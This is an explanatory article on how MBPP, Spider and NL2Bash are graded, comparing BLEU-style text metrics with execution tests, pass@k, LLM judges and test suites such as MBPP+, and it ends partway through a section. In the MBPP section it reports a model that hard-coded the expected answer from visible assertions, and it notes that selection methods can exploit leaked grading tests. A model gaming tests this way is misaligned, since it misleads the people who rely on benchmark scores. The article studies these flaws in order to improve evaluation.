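# MBPP, Spider and NL2Bash: how three code-generation benchmarks are graded, and how the grading affects which selection methods look strong

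## What do MBPP, Spider and NL2Bash ask a model to do?

MBPP, Spider and NL2Bash are public benchmarks for code generation, the task of turning a request in ordinary English into a working program. MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) covers short Python functions. Spider covers queries in SQL, the standard language for getting data out of databases. NL2Bash covers one-line commands for Bash, a text interface for controlling Linux computers. Each benchmark pairs English requests with reference programs, which its makers stored as correct answers. A researcher gives a model a request and scores the program it returns.

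Separate research groups built MBPP, Spider and NL2Bash. The benchmarks became a set when *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (Shi, Fried and colleagues, 2022) used them to compare ways of picking one program from the many a model had written for the same request. Later that year, *Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reused the benchmarks and experimental design for the same purpose.

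### One request from each benchmark

One MBPP problem reads: "Write a function to reverse each list in a given list of lists." Its reference program has four lines:

```python
def reverse_list_lists(lists):
    for l in lists:
        l.sort(reverse = True)
    return lists
```

MBPP also stores three assertions with each problem. An assertion is a line of code that calls the function on a fixed input and specifies the required output. Here the first assertion supplies four lists of ascending numbers, and the required output is each list reversed. The reference program sorts each list from high to low, which is the same as reversing it only if the numbers are ascending. Austin, Odena and colleagues, who created MBPP in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), gave the model all three assertions with the request. Shi and colleagues supplied one, mainly so that the model would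 give the function the right name.

A Spider question can be as short as "What is the number of cars with more than 4 cylinders?", and the reference program is then a single query:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM cars_data WHERE cylinders > 4
```

The query counts the rows of the table `cars_data` in which the column `cylinders` is above 4. Nobody could guess those names from the question, so the model also receives the database's schema, which lists its tables and columns. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) classes this question as easy. Its "extra hard" questions include one about average life expectancy in countries where English is not the official language, which requires a second query nested inside the first.

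In NL2Bash, the request to add executable permission to "pretty-print" has this reference program:

```bash
chmod +x pretty-print
```

The utility `chmod` changes the permissions on a file, and `+x` grants the right to run it as a program. The model gets only the request, without a listing of files or sample output. Many requests have several good answers. For example, *NL2Bash* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2018) lists three quite different commands for displaying the five largest files in a directory and its subdirectories.

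### Two research traditions

Spider and NL2Bash both come from semantic parsing, the branch of language processing that maps sentences to formal representations of their meaning, which are SQL queries in Spider and shell commands in NL2Bash. Older datasets in this field typically covered one database and had the same queries in the training and test data, so a system could do well by memorising. Yu and colleagues designed Spider to prevent this by testing on databases absent from training. The best system they tried matched the reference query on 12.4% of the test questions. Systems of that period learned from thousands of request-program pairs, and researchers compared the output with a stored answer or asked people to judge it.

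MBPP belongs to program synthesis, the project of having computers write programs from a specification, which Austin and colleagues trace to the 1940s and 1950s. The specification was traditionally a set of logical constraints or input-output examples, and the programs were usually written in a small language designed for the purpose. Austin and colleagues instead specify each program with an English sentence and a few examples, and use a large language model rather than a synthesis algorithm to write it in Python. They kept the field's custom of generating many programs per problem and testing them all, which is possible because a machine can check input-output examples.

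### How a language model writes a program

A language model generates text in tokens, short chunks such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) cut the number of tokens needed for code by about 30% by adding special tokens for runs of blank space. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the step until it picks an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it.

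To get Python or SQL out of a general model, researchers often use a few-shot prompt. It contains a few solved examples, each a request followed by its reference program, and ends with the new request. The model then writes the program for that request. Shi and colleagues used three examples per prompt and drew candidates from five different prompts for each problem. The largest model that Austin and colleagues tested solved 58.4% of MBPP problems at least once in 80 attempts when the prompt held three examples, compared with 43.2% when it held none. Swapping one set of examples for another could lower the result considerably.

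There are two basic ways to pick each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt yields the same program every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and repeated runs then yield different programs. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The model first gives each possible token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) gives the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities at temperature $T$:

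$$P_T(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, with scores 2 and 1. At temperature 1, the first has a probability of 0.73. At 0.3, the value Shi and colleagues used for most of their experiments, its probability rises to 0.97, and at 2 it falls to 0.62. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Temperature doesn't change the scores. As *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, it affects only how the software explores a distribution the model has already produced.

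The best sampling temperature depends on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. Austin and colleagues found that low temperatures did better with a single attempt, while higher ones began to solve more problems within ten attempts. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. Higher temperatures produce a more varied batch of programs, which contains more bad ones but is also more likely to include a good one.

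### Choosing a program and scoring it

Each sampled program is a candidate. If the rules allow only one submission per problem, a selection method chooses which candidate to submit. It may use the candidates' text, the probabilities the model gave them, or the outputs they produce when run, but not the correct answer. The benchmark then scores the submitted program with a metric, which uses the correct answer in the form of a reference program or a set of expected outputs.

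Selection methods and metrics are easy to confuse because both can involve running programs or computing BLEU, a text-similarity score borrowed from machine translation. A selection method can run all the candidates on an input and measure their agreement, choosing one whose output most of the others share. A metric can run the submitted program and measure its correctness by checking its output against the expected one. BLEU can compare candidates with one another or the submission with the reference program, and the 2022 study used it both ways on NL2Bash.

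A third quantity, pass@k, sets a limit on what selection can achieve. It is the chance that at least one of $k$ candidates is correct. Suppose a model writes five candidates for a problem and two of them pass the tests. A single random pick succeeds with probability 2/5, so pass@1 is 0.4. For pass@2, count the pairs: five candidates form ten pairs, and three of those pairs contain no correct program, which leaves 7/10, or 0.7. In general, with $n$ candidates of which $c$ are correct, Chen and colleagues estimate

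$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and average the result over all problems. The tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate $\hat p$ and compute $1-(1-\hat p)^k$, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. In the example it gives 0.64 instead of 0.7. The slip is easy to make. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works through a case with 50 correct candidates out of 200 and reports a pass@10 of about 0.94, which is the shortcut's answer; the formula gives 0.95.

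Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an oracle, a hypothetical selector with advance access to the tests that picks a correct candidate whenever there is one. No real selection method can beat the oracle on the same candidates. The first MBPP results already showed a large gap between the oracle and a random pick. In the three-example setting above, 58.4% of the problems had at least one correct candidate, but only 16.8% of all the candidates were correct, so a random pick would have succeeded about one time in six.

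Selection can recover part of the difference. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that Chen and colleagues wrote by hand, a version of Codex solved 37.7% with a single sample. Choosing the sample with the highest average token probability out of 100 raised that to 44.5%, compared with an oracle score of 77.5%. The gap is smaller for newer models, but it remains. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on a version of HumanEval with extra tests, drawing ten candidates per problem. Averaged over the models, a single sample scored 75.4%, the paper's selection method 82.6%, and the oracle about 87%. Selection has more to gain on harder tasks. In *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026), where the task was to recover source code from compiled programs, random choice scored 16 to 33 percentage points below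 the oracle.

### The three benchmarks compared

| | MBPP | Spider | NL2Bash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Python | SQL | Bash |
| Year | 2021 | 2018 | 2018 |
| Size | 974 problems | 10,181 questions on 200 databases | 9,305 request-command pairs |
| Test split | 500 problems | 2,147 questions; the 2022 selection studies use the 1,034 development questions | 606 pairs |
| Input besides the request | One to three assertions | Table and column names | None |
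| Original metric | Share of problems that any of 80 candidates solves; share of candidates that are correct | Exact set match with the reference query | Majority vote of three programmers |
| Metric in the 2022 selection studies | Execution accuracy: all three assertions pass | Execution accuracy: same result as the reference query on the same database | Character-level BLEU against the reference command |

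The selection studies changed the metric for all three benchmarks. MBPP changed least. The studies kept its tests but allowed only one submission per problem, whereas Austin and colleagues had counted a problem as solved if any of 80 submissions passed. The studies graded Spider by execution instead of exact set match, which compares the clauses of two queries as unordered sets and ignores specific values, such as the 4 in the question about cylinders. Yu and colleagues had also defined execution accuracy but did not report it at first. For NL2Bash, the studies replaced human judgement with text similarity, even though Lin and colleagues had warned that BLEU captures the meaning of formal languages poorly.

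In the 2022 study that combined the three benchmarks, Shi and colleagues ran the submitted programs only for MBPP and Spider, although people often describe all three benchmarks as "execution-graded". They did not run the Bash commands because doing so is difficult in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty command can do no harm. Zhang and colleagues scored NL2Bash by text for a similar reason.

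Similar scores on these benchmarks can mean different things. In the main results of Zhang and colleagues, a random pick among one Codex model's filtered candidates scores 58.1 on MBPP and 60.0 on NL2Bash. The MBPP score is the percentage of problems solved, while the NL2Bash score is an average of textual similarity and doesn't show how many of the commands would have worked.

In *InterCode*, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) later graded tasks from all three benchmarks by running the code. They had to rework the Bash requests and build file systems for the commands to act on, which left 200 tasks from NL2Bash, alongside 1,034 from Spider and 117 from MBPP. Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025) have since corrected and extended the Bash part in *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*.

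## How does grading by text differ from grading by execution?

Text-based grading compares the text of the submitted program with that of a reference program, while execution grading runs the submitted program and checks the result. Comparing text works in any language and is safe because the program is never run, so the 2022 selection studies used it instead of execution for NL2Bash. But it can give a low score to a correct program that is written differently from the reference, or a high score to an incorrect one that resembles it.

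### How BLEU works

Human judges could take weeks or months to rate a machine-translation system, so Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed BLEU, a quick substitute that counts the short runs of words a machine's translation shares with a professional's. A run of $n$ consecutive tokens is an n-gram, and the usual version, BLEU-4, counts n-grams of one to four tokens.

For each length $n$, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the submission's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, a rule known as clipping. Without clipping, the output "the the the the the the the" would have a perfect single-word precision of 7/7 against "The cat is on the mat". With clipping it gets 2/7. BLEU-4 is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty $BP$:

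$$\text{BLEU-4} = BP \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the submission and $r$ is the length of the reference. The penalty exists because a two-word fragment can have perfect precision. Scores run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100.

A geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero. Papineni and colleagues expected this to be extremely rare because they summed the counts over a whole test corpus before computing the precisions. They also warned that scores on individual sentences often differ from human judgement. They did not design the metric to score a single nine-token shell command. The usual remedy is smoothing, which keeps the precisions above zero. One common version adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of every precision except $p_1$.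 Scores from different versions are not interchangeable.

The researcher must also choose what unit of text to score. `+7` is one unit at token level but two at character level, where every character counts separately, including spaces and punctuation. The selection studies scored NL2Bash at character level.

### Four commands and their scores

Take this command as the reference:

```bash
find . -type f -name "*.log" -mtime +7 -delete
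```

The command deletes regular files in the current directory and its subdirectories if their names end in `.log` and their contents haven't changed for more than a week. Splitting the command at the spaces gives nine tokens, which make eight pairs, seven triples and six runs of four.

Changing `+7` to `-7` makes the command delete the recent logs and keep the old ones. Only one token differs, and it sits in two pairs, two triples and two runs of four. The lengths are equal, so the brevity penalty is 1, and the score is

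$$\left(\frac{8}{9}\cdot\frac{6}{8}\cdot\frac{5}{7}\cdot\frac{4}{6}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.75$$

If the command keeps `+7` but lists the three conditions in a different order, it still deletes the same files. The precisions for single tokens, pairs, runs of three and runs of four are 9/9, 4/8, 0/7 and 0/6, so the score is 0. The table adds two more submissions, one that deletes nothing and one that deletes the right files by calling `rm`.

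| Submitted command | Effect | Token BLEU-4 | Token BLEU-4, smoothed | Character BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `find . -type f -name "*.log" -mtime -7 -delete` | Wrong: deletes recent logs | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| `find . -type f -name "*.log" -mtime +7` | Wrong: only lists old logs | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| `find . -mtime +7 -name "*.log" -type f -delete` | Right | 0 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| `find . -type f -name "*.log" -mtime +7 -exec rm {} +` | Right | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

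At token level, both wrong commands outscore both right ones. The command that only lists files has perfect precision and loses a little for being short. Matching characters instead of tokens fixes the reordering problem, because most runs of four characters lie inside a token or next to one space, and 39 of the 43 remain after the reordering. But the command that deletes the wrong files now scores 0.94, well above the correct `rm` version. No pass mark in any of the three columns accepts both right commands and rejects both wrong ones, so text matching produces both false positives and false negatives.

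Storing more references helps up to a point. Papineni and colleagues found that a human translator scored 0.26 against two reference translations and 0.35 against four. But the three conditions in the command above can be written in six orders, and using a different utility adds more variants. Spider's exact set match ignores the order of clauses, but it still compares written queries.

### Running the program instead

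To grade by execution, the benchmark's makers choose inputs and determine the required output for each. They can write the outputs down, as in MBPP's assertions, or get them by running the reference program, as with Spider's queries. The grader runs the submission on the same inputs and accepts it if every output matches. One small test would grade all four commands correctly. For each command, the grader would put an old log and a recent log in an empty directory, run the command, and check which files remain. Both right commands would leave only the recent log, the `-7` version would leave only the old one, and the listing command would leave both.

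Passing such a test shows only that the code gives the expected results on the inputs tested. A submission that leaves out `-type f`, the condition that restricts the search to ordinary files, also passes unless the test directory contains an old, empty folder with a name ending in `.log`. Likewise, the sorting solution to MBPP's list-reversal problem passes if every test list is in ascending order, but it turns 3, 1, 2 into 3, 2, 1 instead of 2, 1, 3.

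Two programs are equivalent if they behave the same on every possible input. Equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine it correctly for all pairs of programs. For any program M, one can write a program Q that runs M silently and then prints 0. Q is equivalent to a program that only prints 0 if and only if M eventually stops. A universal equivalence checker could therefore tell whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Westenfelder and colleagues note that this limit applies to Bash, which is a full programming language. The limit doesn't rule out proofs for particular pairs, such as the reordered `find` command, but a benchmark needs a method that works on whatever the model writes.

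Execution grading instead checks a program's behaviour on a sample of inputs. If a wrong program misbehaves on a share $q$ of inputs and the tests are independent random draws, it passes $m$ tests with probability $(1-q)^m$. A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs passes three tests 86% of the time and 100 tests 0.6% of the time. Real test inputs are hand-picked rather than random, so they may catch more or fewer wrong programs than this formula predicts, but the number of tests still matters. Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, count an average of 3 tests per problem in MBPP, 7.7 in HumanEval and 21.2 in APPS, a collection of programming-contest problems.

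Running code also takes preparation. The inputs have to make sense for the task. If a function expects a sorted list and its length, for example, random values will mostly produce nonsense. The code needs a sandbox, and for commands that change files, someone must restore the original state after each run. Each run also needs a time limit, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will finish, so a correct but slow program may fail.

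Finally, the grader needs a rule for comparing outputs, and requiring an exact match can reject correct code. In Python, `0.1 + 0.2` gives 0.30000000000000004, so a test that checks for exactly 0.3 rejects a correct sum. Austin and colleagues found such exact comparisons among MBPP's own tests. Westenfelder and colleagues give an example in Bash, where `du -s .` and `du -d 0 -h` both report a directory's disk usage but in different formats.

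Execution can therefore produce false negatives too, but they come from bad tests and overly strict comparisons. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), language models wrote test suites from the task description alone. The suites rejected 94% to 99.8% of wrong solutions but accepted only 19% to 42% of correct ones. Running the reference program through the tests first is a simple safeguard. Suites that accepted the reference program rejected at most 5% of the other correct solutions. Austin and colleagues had made this check for every MBPP problem. With sound tests and a fair comparison rule, the remaining errors are mostly false positives, which more tests can reduce, while text matching has no comparable remedy for its errors.

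### Metrics built for code

Several groups have tried to make text comparison more sensitive to what code does. The best-known early attempt is from Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, who combined BLEU with three other scores:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha\,\text{BLEU} + \beta\,\text{BLEU}_{\text{weight}} + \gamma\,\text{Match}_{\text{ast}} + \delta\,\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$$

The four weights add up to one. $\text{BLEU}_{\text{weight}}$ gives the language's keywords, such as `return`, five times the weight of other tokens. $\text{Match}_{\text{ast}}$ compares syntax trees, which show how the parts of a program nest, after removing all names. $\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$ compares data flow, meaning which variable each value comes from. In the paper's example, a function for the mean of an array, the submission returns `x` and the reference returns `y`. BLEU is 95 out of 100 and the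 syntax trees match completely, so only the data-flow comparison detects the mistake.

Ren and colleagues had ten programmers rate the output of several systems from 1 to 5. Across three tasks, the correlation between a system's average rating and its average score was 0.97 to 0.98 for CodeBLEU and 0.92 to 0.97 for BLEU. Each of these high correlations was computed from only three or four systems, some far better than others, and almost any sensible measure would rank such systems correctly. Grading a single submission is much harder, because the metric has to separate a right program from a wrong one written for the same request.

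In *Out of the BLEU* (2022), Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues had 16 programmers grade five code generators' answers to 472 Python requests from the CoNaLa dataset. Most of the answers were one line long. The researchers created dozens of additional systems by swapping better or worse answers into each system's output, which let them compare thousands of pairs. BLEU and the human grades disagreed about which system was better, or whether there was a real difference, in 18% of pairs. CodeBLEU disagreed with the human grades in 17%. The best of the six metrics was chrF, which compares runs of one to six characters, at 8%. Among the original five systems, BLEU gave Codex and an older system about 33 out of 100 each, while the programmers' grades came to 60 for Codex and 40 for the older system.

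Later metrics use neural networks. *CodeBERTScore* (2023) turns the tokens of both programs into embeddings, lists of numbers that place tokens with similar uses close together, and compares those. CodeScore uses a language model trained to predict the share of tests a program would pass. *ICE-Score* (2023) asks a language model to grade the code.

### How well do the scores agree with tests and people?

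*MATCH* (Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues, 2025) compares these metrics on three datasets and introduces a new one, also called MATCH, which scores a program against the English request without a reference program. The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and the tests or human graders. A value of 1 means that both put the programs in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

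| Metric | HumanEval (Python): passes all tests | MBPP-Eval: share of about 100 tests passed | CoNaLa: programmers' grades, 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| chrF | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| ICE-Score | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| CodeScore | not tested | 0.49 | not tested |
| MATCH | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

BLEU and CodeBLEU do poorly throughout, and Austin and colleagues also found little correlation between BLEU and passing MBPP's tests. The two strongest metrics, MATCH and CodeScore, had an advantage because they were trained on graded programs from the same dataset, though for CodeScore this was true only on MBPP-Eval. Most of the metrics agree better with the programmers than with the tests, probably because the programmers could give 3 out of 4 to code that needed a small repair.

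The ranking of the metrics is more trustworthy than the exact values. *CodeBERTScore* reports a correlation of 0.54 for BLEU on grades from the same pool of CoNaLa answers, twice the value in the table. The values depend on which programs a study includes and on whether it averages the correlations for each problem or computes one correlation across all programs. *ICE-Score* reports both kinds of correlation for this reason.

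Correlations on ordinary samples can also make a metric seem better than it is, because bad programs often look bad too. To separate appearance from behaviour, Dristi and Dwyer took 1,000 pairs of programs that do the same job, one slowly and one fast. An ideal metric would give every pair the same top score, but the scores rose and fell with how similar the programs looked, with a correlation of 0.87 for CodeBLEU and 0.88 for CodeBERTScore. They then built 3,117 pairs designed to mislead the metrics, either by making a tiny change that alters a program's behaviour or by rewriting it for speed. They ran both programs in each pair on 1,000 to 2,000 generated inputs to check whether the two behaved the same.

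One of Dristi and Dwyer's examples is a function that checks whether a word reads the same backwards. Changing `!=` to `==` breaks the function but leaves its text 99% similar to the original, while a correct one-line rewrite is only 48% similar. In a smaller experiment, CodeBLEU averaged 0.49 on pairs that behaved identically and 0.97 on pairs that looked nearly identical but behaved differently. The `find` commands above show the same problem. Dristi and Dwyer chose their pairs to be difficult, so these are not typical error rates. But selection methods often choose among programs that one model wrote for one request, and those programs may well look alike too.

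### Language models as judges

A language model can judge a program without running it, and in principle it can reason about the program's behaviour. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models as judges of 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions. The best, GPT-4-turbo, still often misjudged correctness. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) reports recognition rates of 57% to 67% on MBPP for three models of the same era when they were asked only whether the code met the requirement.

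The typical mistake of an LLM judge is to reject correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that five models rejected a substantial share of correct programs on MBPP and two other benchmarks, and that the problem became severe when the prompt asked for more than a verdict. When asked for an explanation as well, one model stopped accepting any faulty MBPP programs but rejected more of the correct ones. Some newer models still reject many correct programs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test by Mahmud of twelve current models on Verilog, a language for designing circuits. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. The best judges are now very good, but a benchmark score would depend heavily on which judge the researchers picked. *Bias in the Loop*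 (2026) reports that verdicts also change with the wording of the prompt and the format of the task.

### What text metrics are still good for

The 2025 survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes pass@k, which depends on running tests, as the de facto standard for code generation. Text metrics are still widely used, though. Dristi and Dwyer found 93 papers from 2021 to 2025 that used CodeBLEU for evaluation.

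One reason to grade by text is that it takes fewer resources. BLEU needs a stored answer and a fraction of a second, while execution needs tests and a working environment for every language. Ghoummaid and colleagues point out that both can be hard to obtain for languages such as Verilog and COBOL. Grading by text is also safer, because checking the `-7` command by execution means letting it delete the wrong files.

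One argument for grading by text is that it can give partial credit. Evtikhiev and colleagues give the example of a request to "Get rid of None values in dictionary d". One answer filters the dictionary roughly correctly but has an extra closing bracket, so it won't run. Another just lists all the values. Both fail every test, but a programmer would much rather have the first. In *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, Naik (2024) found evidence that text metrics reflect this kind of closeness. Across ten models and two benchmarks, embedding-based scores had a correlation of 0.16 with correctness but 0.72 with editing effort.

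However, partial credit based on text can be badly wrong. For a request to join the strings "a", "b" and "c", Evtikhiev and colleagues show that the useless answer `set(['a','b','b'])` gets a BLEU score of 48 out of 100. Execution can also give partial credit, by measuring the share of tests passed, but a program that won't run still gets nothing. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) sensibly tracks CodeBLEU during training, because pass@1 marks each program only right or wrong and is hard to read early on, but never uses CodeBLEU to decide which model is better.

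## What does passing the tests in MBPP show?

A program passes an MBPP problem if it satisfies all three of the problem's assertions. Passing is good evidence that a program is correct, but some wrong programs also pass, and flaws in the problems make some reasonable programs fail. The prompt often includes the assertions, and the model's training data may include the solution.

### The problems and the scoring rule

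Crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of Python wrote the 974 problems for Austin and colleagues. Each worker wrote a short description, a self-contained function that solved the problem, and three assertions that the function had to pass. The instructions asked for descriptions that a person could turn into code without asking questions. Workers could look things up online, so some solutions may have already existed there.

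The tasks are small. The median reference program has five lines, and the longest has 50. In a random sample of 100 problems, 58 were mathematical, 43 involved lists and 19 involved strings, with some problems in more than one group. Some tasks need only a standard library function, while others require outside knowledge, such as the definition of a particular integer sequence.

Austin and colleagues set aside 10 problems as examples for prompts, 374 for fine-tuning (further training on solved problems), 90 for validation and 500 for testing.

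In the paper's best-known result, the largest model, with 137 billion parameters, solved 59.6% of the test problems. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 80 sampled programs passed its tests, and for many of the solved problems only one or two did. Austin and colleagues defend this way of counting by arguing that a user could run the tests and discard the programs that fail. Their argument assumes that the user has tests and that the tests catch wrong programs.

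Drawing 80 samples also makes it more likely that a wrong program will pass the tests. Suppose the model cannot solve a problem, but each of its wrong programs has a 1% chance of passing the three assertions. With 80 independent attempts, at least one would pass $1 - 0.99^{80}$, or 55%, of the time. Programs from one model tend to share mistakes, so the real figure could be quite different, but one pass in 80 attempts is weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt.

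### Unclear requests and faulty tests

Some problems were unclear or badly tested. One asked for the number of squares in a rectangle, with no further detail. Another asked for the most common words in a dictionary, but its assertions required exactly four words in descending order of frequency. Other problems had unusual function signatures (a function's inputs and output), such as one that took a list and its length as separate inputs.

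Austin and colleagues therefore went through part of the dataset by hand, dropping some problems and editing others. This left 426 problems with standard signatures, unambiguous requests and tests that matched the text. To measure the effect, they took 100 problems in both the original and the edited dataset. The editing had changed the request or the tests in 71 of them.

| Model size (parameters) | Original problems: solved by any sample | Edited problems: solved by any sample | Original problems: samples that pass | Edited problems: samples that pass |
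|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 35% | 45% | 4.5% | 7.4% |
| 68 billion | 48% | 61% | 8.0% | 13.0% |
| 137 billion | 63% | 79% | 20.8% | 31.9% |

The models were the same in both runs, so most of the increase came from the editing. A little of it was luck, since about two of the 16 additional problems that the largest model solved had not been edited.

Austin and colleagues then read the 38 problems that a model had solved in only one of the two versions. In 15 of them, the editors had changed only the request, and 11 of those changes supplied missing detail, such as the need to flatten a nested list before adding up its numbers. In other cases, the old tests were at fault because they required a list in a particular order when the order did not matter, or, at least once, expected text that looked like a list instead of an actual list. The original scores therefore understated what the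 models could do when the task was clear.

### Wrong programs that pass

Task 11 asks for a function "to remove first and last occurrence of a given character from the string". Its three assertions require that removing `l` from `hello` gives `heo`, removing `a` from `abcda` gives `bcd`, and removing `P` from `PHP` gives `H`. This program passes all three:

```python
def remove_Occ(s, ch):
    return s.replace(ch, "")
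```

The program above deletes every occurrence of the character. The character occurs exactly twice in each test string, so deleting the first and last occurrences is the same as deleting them all. Austin and colleagues found that all of their best model's solutions to this problem made the same mistake. They wrote an additional test with the string `hellolloll`, for which the right answer is `helollol`, but the program returns `heoo`.

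To see how common such cases were, they wrote similarly demanding tests for 50 of the 500 test problems. The model had solved 33 of the 50 under the original assertions but solved 29 with the extra tests, so four of the 33 apparent successes (12%) were false positives.

That estimate is rough because it comes from only 33 problems, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 27%. It is also a share of problems rather than programs, since a problem still counted as solved if any of the model's programs passed the extra tests. The share of wrong programs among all those that passed the original assertions may have been higher, and that share matters more when a selection method submits only one program.

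A model can also pass by copying the answers from the assertions. One MBPP problem is to write a function that recognises Woodall numbers, which have the form $n \cdot 2^n - 1$ and begin 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383. The assertions require True for 383 and False for 254 and 200. The model wrote a function that returns True for 383 and False for everything else. A function that only checked whether the number was odd would also have passed. Austin and colleagues found that such hard-coding was very rare.

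The assertions still catch many mistakes. Over 63% of the largest model's failures were programs that ran without crashing but gave a wrong answer. Often the model had solved a more familiar problem with similar wording. For example, when asked for the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits, it wrote a program that returned the largest digit.

Text similarity would have been a poor substitute for the test assertions. Austin and colleagues found little correlation across problems between the average BLEU score of the 137-billion-parameter model's samples and the share of samples that passed.

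### Assertions in the prompt

Austin and colleagues put all three of the assertions used for grading in the prompt. Researchers still do this, for example in *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026). An assertion gives the function's name, shows the form of the inputs, and can clear up an ambiguous request. The assertions for the dictionary problem show that the function should return four words.

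With three assertions in the prompt, the 2021 model solved only three more problems than with one, and Austin and colleagues concluded that it mostly wasn't using the assertions to work out what the program should do. It was also bad at predicting the output of MBPP's reference programs on a given input. Its accuracy never exceeded 29%, whatever information they put in the prompt.

Newer models are far better at predicting what code will output. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 98.0% on output prediction in CRUXEval, a set of 800 short Python functions. A model with that ability can check a draft against the assertions before it answers, so the 2021 finding may no longer hold.

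Visible assertions cause a bigger problem when a selection method can run them. *PaT* (2026) warns that they can leak the answers to methods that select or repair programs. A method that samples 80 programs, runs the prompt's three assertions on each, and submits a program that passes will score the same as the oracle, because both use the grading tests. If the prompt contains only one assertion, as in the study by Shi and colleagues, the other two still provide an independent check.

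### EvalPlus and MBPP+

The main effort to make the tests stricter is EvalPlus, which began with the HumanEval problems. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT each reference program with a few of its tests and asked for inputs that would probe difficult cases. Software then generated many variations of those inputs, such as by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. Rules for each problem removed inputs the function wasn't meant to handle. The reference program's output on each remaining input became the required output.

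This raised the average number of tests per HumanEval problem from 9.6 to 764. Across 26 models, pass@k fell by as much as 19% to 29%, depending on $k$, and some models changed rank. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the stricter ones.

MBPP+ applies the same approach to hand-verified MBPP problems. According to EvalPlus, it has 35 times as many tests as the original, or roughly a hundred per problem. In early results, the extra tests lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score from 83.5% to 70.7% and Gemini Pro's from 72.9% to 57.9%. Of the programs that had passed the original assertions, 15% of GPT-4 Turbo's and 21% of Gemini Pro's failed the extra tests. Both shares are higher than the 12% in the 2021 check, possibly in part because EvalPlus grades a single program per problem instead of looking for one good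 program among 80.

Some of those rejected programs may have been correct, because hand-verification left some errors in MBPP. In April 2024, EvalPlus cut MBPP+ from 399 tasks to 378 after finding wrong tests carried over from the original dataset, and told users to expect scores about four percentage points higher. Two months later it improved the reference programs for three more tasks.

A faulty reference program does more harm in MBPP+ than in the original MBPP, because it determines the required output for every new input. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell, Ni and Cohan, 2024) gives an example from the original MBPP. The task is to count the positive numbers in a list, but the reference program tests for `num >= 0`, so it counts zero as positive. This has no effect if none of the test lists contains a zero, but if the program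 generated the expected answer for a list with a zero, the grader would reject a correct submission.

There is also a limit to what more tests can achieve. The formula $(1-q)^m$, for the chance that a wrong program passes $m$ tests, assumes that the tests are independent. Tests generated in the same way tend to catch the same mistakes. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, approximate the number of independent tests that $n$ correlated ones are worth as

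$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

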